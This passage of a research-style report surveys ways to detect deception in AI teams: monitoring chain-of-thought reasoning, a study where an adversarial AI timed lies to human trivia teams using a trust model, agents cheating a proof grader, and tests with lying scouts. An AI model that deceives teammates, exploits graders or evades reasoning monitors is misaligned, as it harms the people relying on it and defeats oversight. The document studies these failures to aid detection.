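If a model reasons in writing before it acts, an observer may be able to read why it sent a message. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that developers can monitor this reasoning for an intent to misbehave, although they will miss some misbehaviour and this kind of monitoring may easily stop working.

An agent's reasoning can help tell deception from a mistake when the messages look the same. In Agarwal and colleagues' game, each speaker privately recorded whether its statement was deceptive and why. Such records can distinguish an agent that deliberately left out a fact to protect its role from one that may have left it out only because it was unsure of it.

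Reasoning that mentions no plan to deceive is much weaker evidence of honesty. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the agents' private reasoning did not help a classifier distinguish planned betrayals from accidents. The classifier considered only single words and pairs of words, so a careful reader might have done better. Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in the tests behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

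### Human teammates

People who work with an AI usually have to judge it by its advice and results. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this when the AI is trying to harm the team. They recruited 25 teams of three university students to play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered a question individually, saw the AI's answer, and discussed what to do. Each student then divided influence points among the three students and the AI. The team scored the points given to members with the right answer, and everyone learned the right answer before the next round.

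Suppose each of three students gives 40% of their points to the AI and 20% to each student, including themselves. If two students are right, the team scores 80% of the maximum when the AI is also right and 40% when it is wrong. A trusted AI can therefore lower the team's score a lot with one wrong answer, but the students will probably give it fewer points next time.

The AI gave correct answers 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. It then began to attack. To decide when a wrong answer would do the most harm, it used a model of how the students' trust would change. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student with the best record so far, if that student was wrong in that round. This made the false answer look more credible.

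The researchers tested two models of trust. An attacker with a neural network trained on earlier teams' behaviour significantly lowered the average score per round (*p* < 0.01). An attacker with a simpler formula, based on counts of the AI's right and wrong answers, lowered it too, but not significantly (*p* = 0.12). Both comparisons use the first ten rounds as the baseline. No team played the last 15 rounds without an attack, so tiredness or other changes during the game could explain part of the drop. But the two attackers' effects differed significantly (*p* < 0.05), which suggests that the better model of trust made the AI more harmful.

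Against the neural-network attacker, the students noticed that something was wrong and gave fewer and fewer points to the AI's answers. But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came only after the AI had done significant harm. Giving the AI fewer points also doesn't show that the students recognised an attack, since they would have had the same reason to distrust an honest AI that had become less accurate.

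### Machine teammates

Musaffar and colleagues also replayed the games for four language models, giving them each player's record, the students' discussion and everyone's answers, then asking them to divide the points. The attack significantly lowered the scores of all four. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students overall, but it and o3-mini, the other model that reasons before answering, lost the most during the attack, largely because they had scored highest before it.

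Agents can better expose misconduct if they can inspect one another's work. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told them to collaborate and not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader, and others picked it up from a shared library of accepted solutions. In all, 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited solutions, boycotted the cheating or filed complaints.

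The false proofs deceived the grader and anyone who trusted its results. The library helped the cheating spread, but it also put the evidence where honest agents could find it. An agent that privately withholds a fact leaves no such evidence. Complaints are also less useful when agents often accuse honest colleagues, as the suspicion of the Seer and Doctor shows.

Agents that become more suspicious may also ignore honest partners who know something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested both sides of this problem. In one experiment, a Claude model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the other scouts' reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos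 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

In the other experiment, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

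An agent that always sides with the majority against a lone dissenter will reject a liar, but also a member who alone has the decisive fact. If it always believes the dissenter, the liar will deceive it. Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other, though the experiments did not vary an agent's level of trust to test this. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so better judgement can apparently reduce both kinds of error. An agent could, for instance, give more weight to a source whose earlier reports proved right, or ask a lone dissenter for evidence.

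A contradiction shows that a report is wrong but doesn't show whether it is a lie. If each team member alone can observe its part of the situation, there may be no contradiction to find.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in what they require and in the mistakes they tend to make.

| Method | Access needed | Common cause of false alarms | Can it tell deception from incompetence? |
|---|---|---|---|
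| Changing messages | The ability to rerun the team | The receiver reacts to an unfamiliar message | Only if the experimenter also varies what the sender knows or stands to gain |
| Probing activations | A model's internal activity and labelled examples | Small error rates add up over many turns | Sometimes, if the labels reflect what the model believed |
| Reading reasoning | The model's private text | An agent considers deceiving a partner but doesn't do it | Often when it states a motive, but not when it leaves the motive out |
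| Relying on teammates | Only what the teammates can see | Honest members hedge, keep secrets or make mistakes | Rarely |

Complaints from teammates and rises in regret are easy to monitor and can help identify which runs are worth examining with more demanding tests. If the problem disappears when a program takes over one side of the exchange, as in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, the failure probably lies on that side.

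The investigator can then rerun the suspicious exchange with an accurate message. If the partner now chooses correctly, the original message or silence did harm. Next, the investigator can ask the sender for the same fact in a setting where it has no reason to hide it. If the sender can't give the right answer, it was probably mistaken or confused. If it can, the investigator can test for intent by varying whether the partner's error benefits the sender. A sender that misreports the fact equally often whether or not it benefits is more likely to have trouble communicating than to be deceiving its partner.
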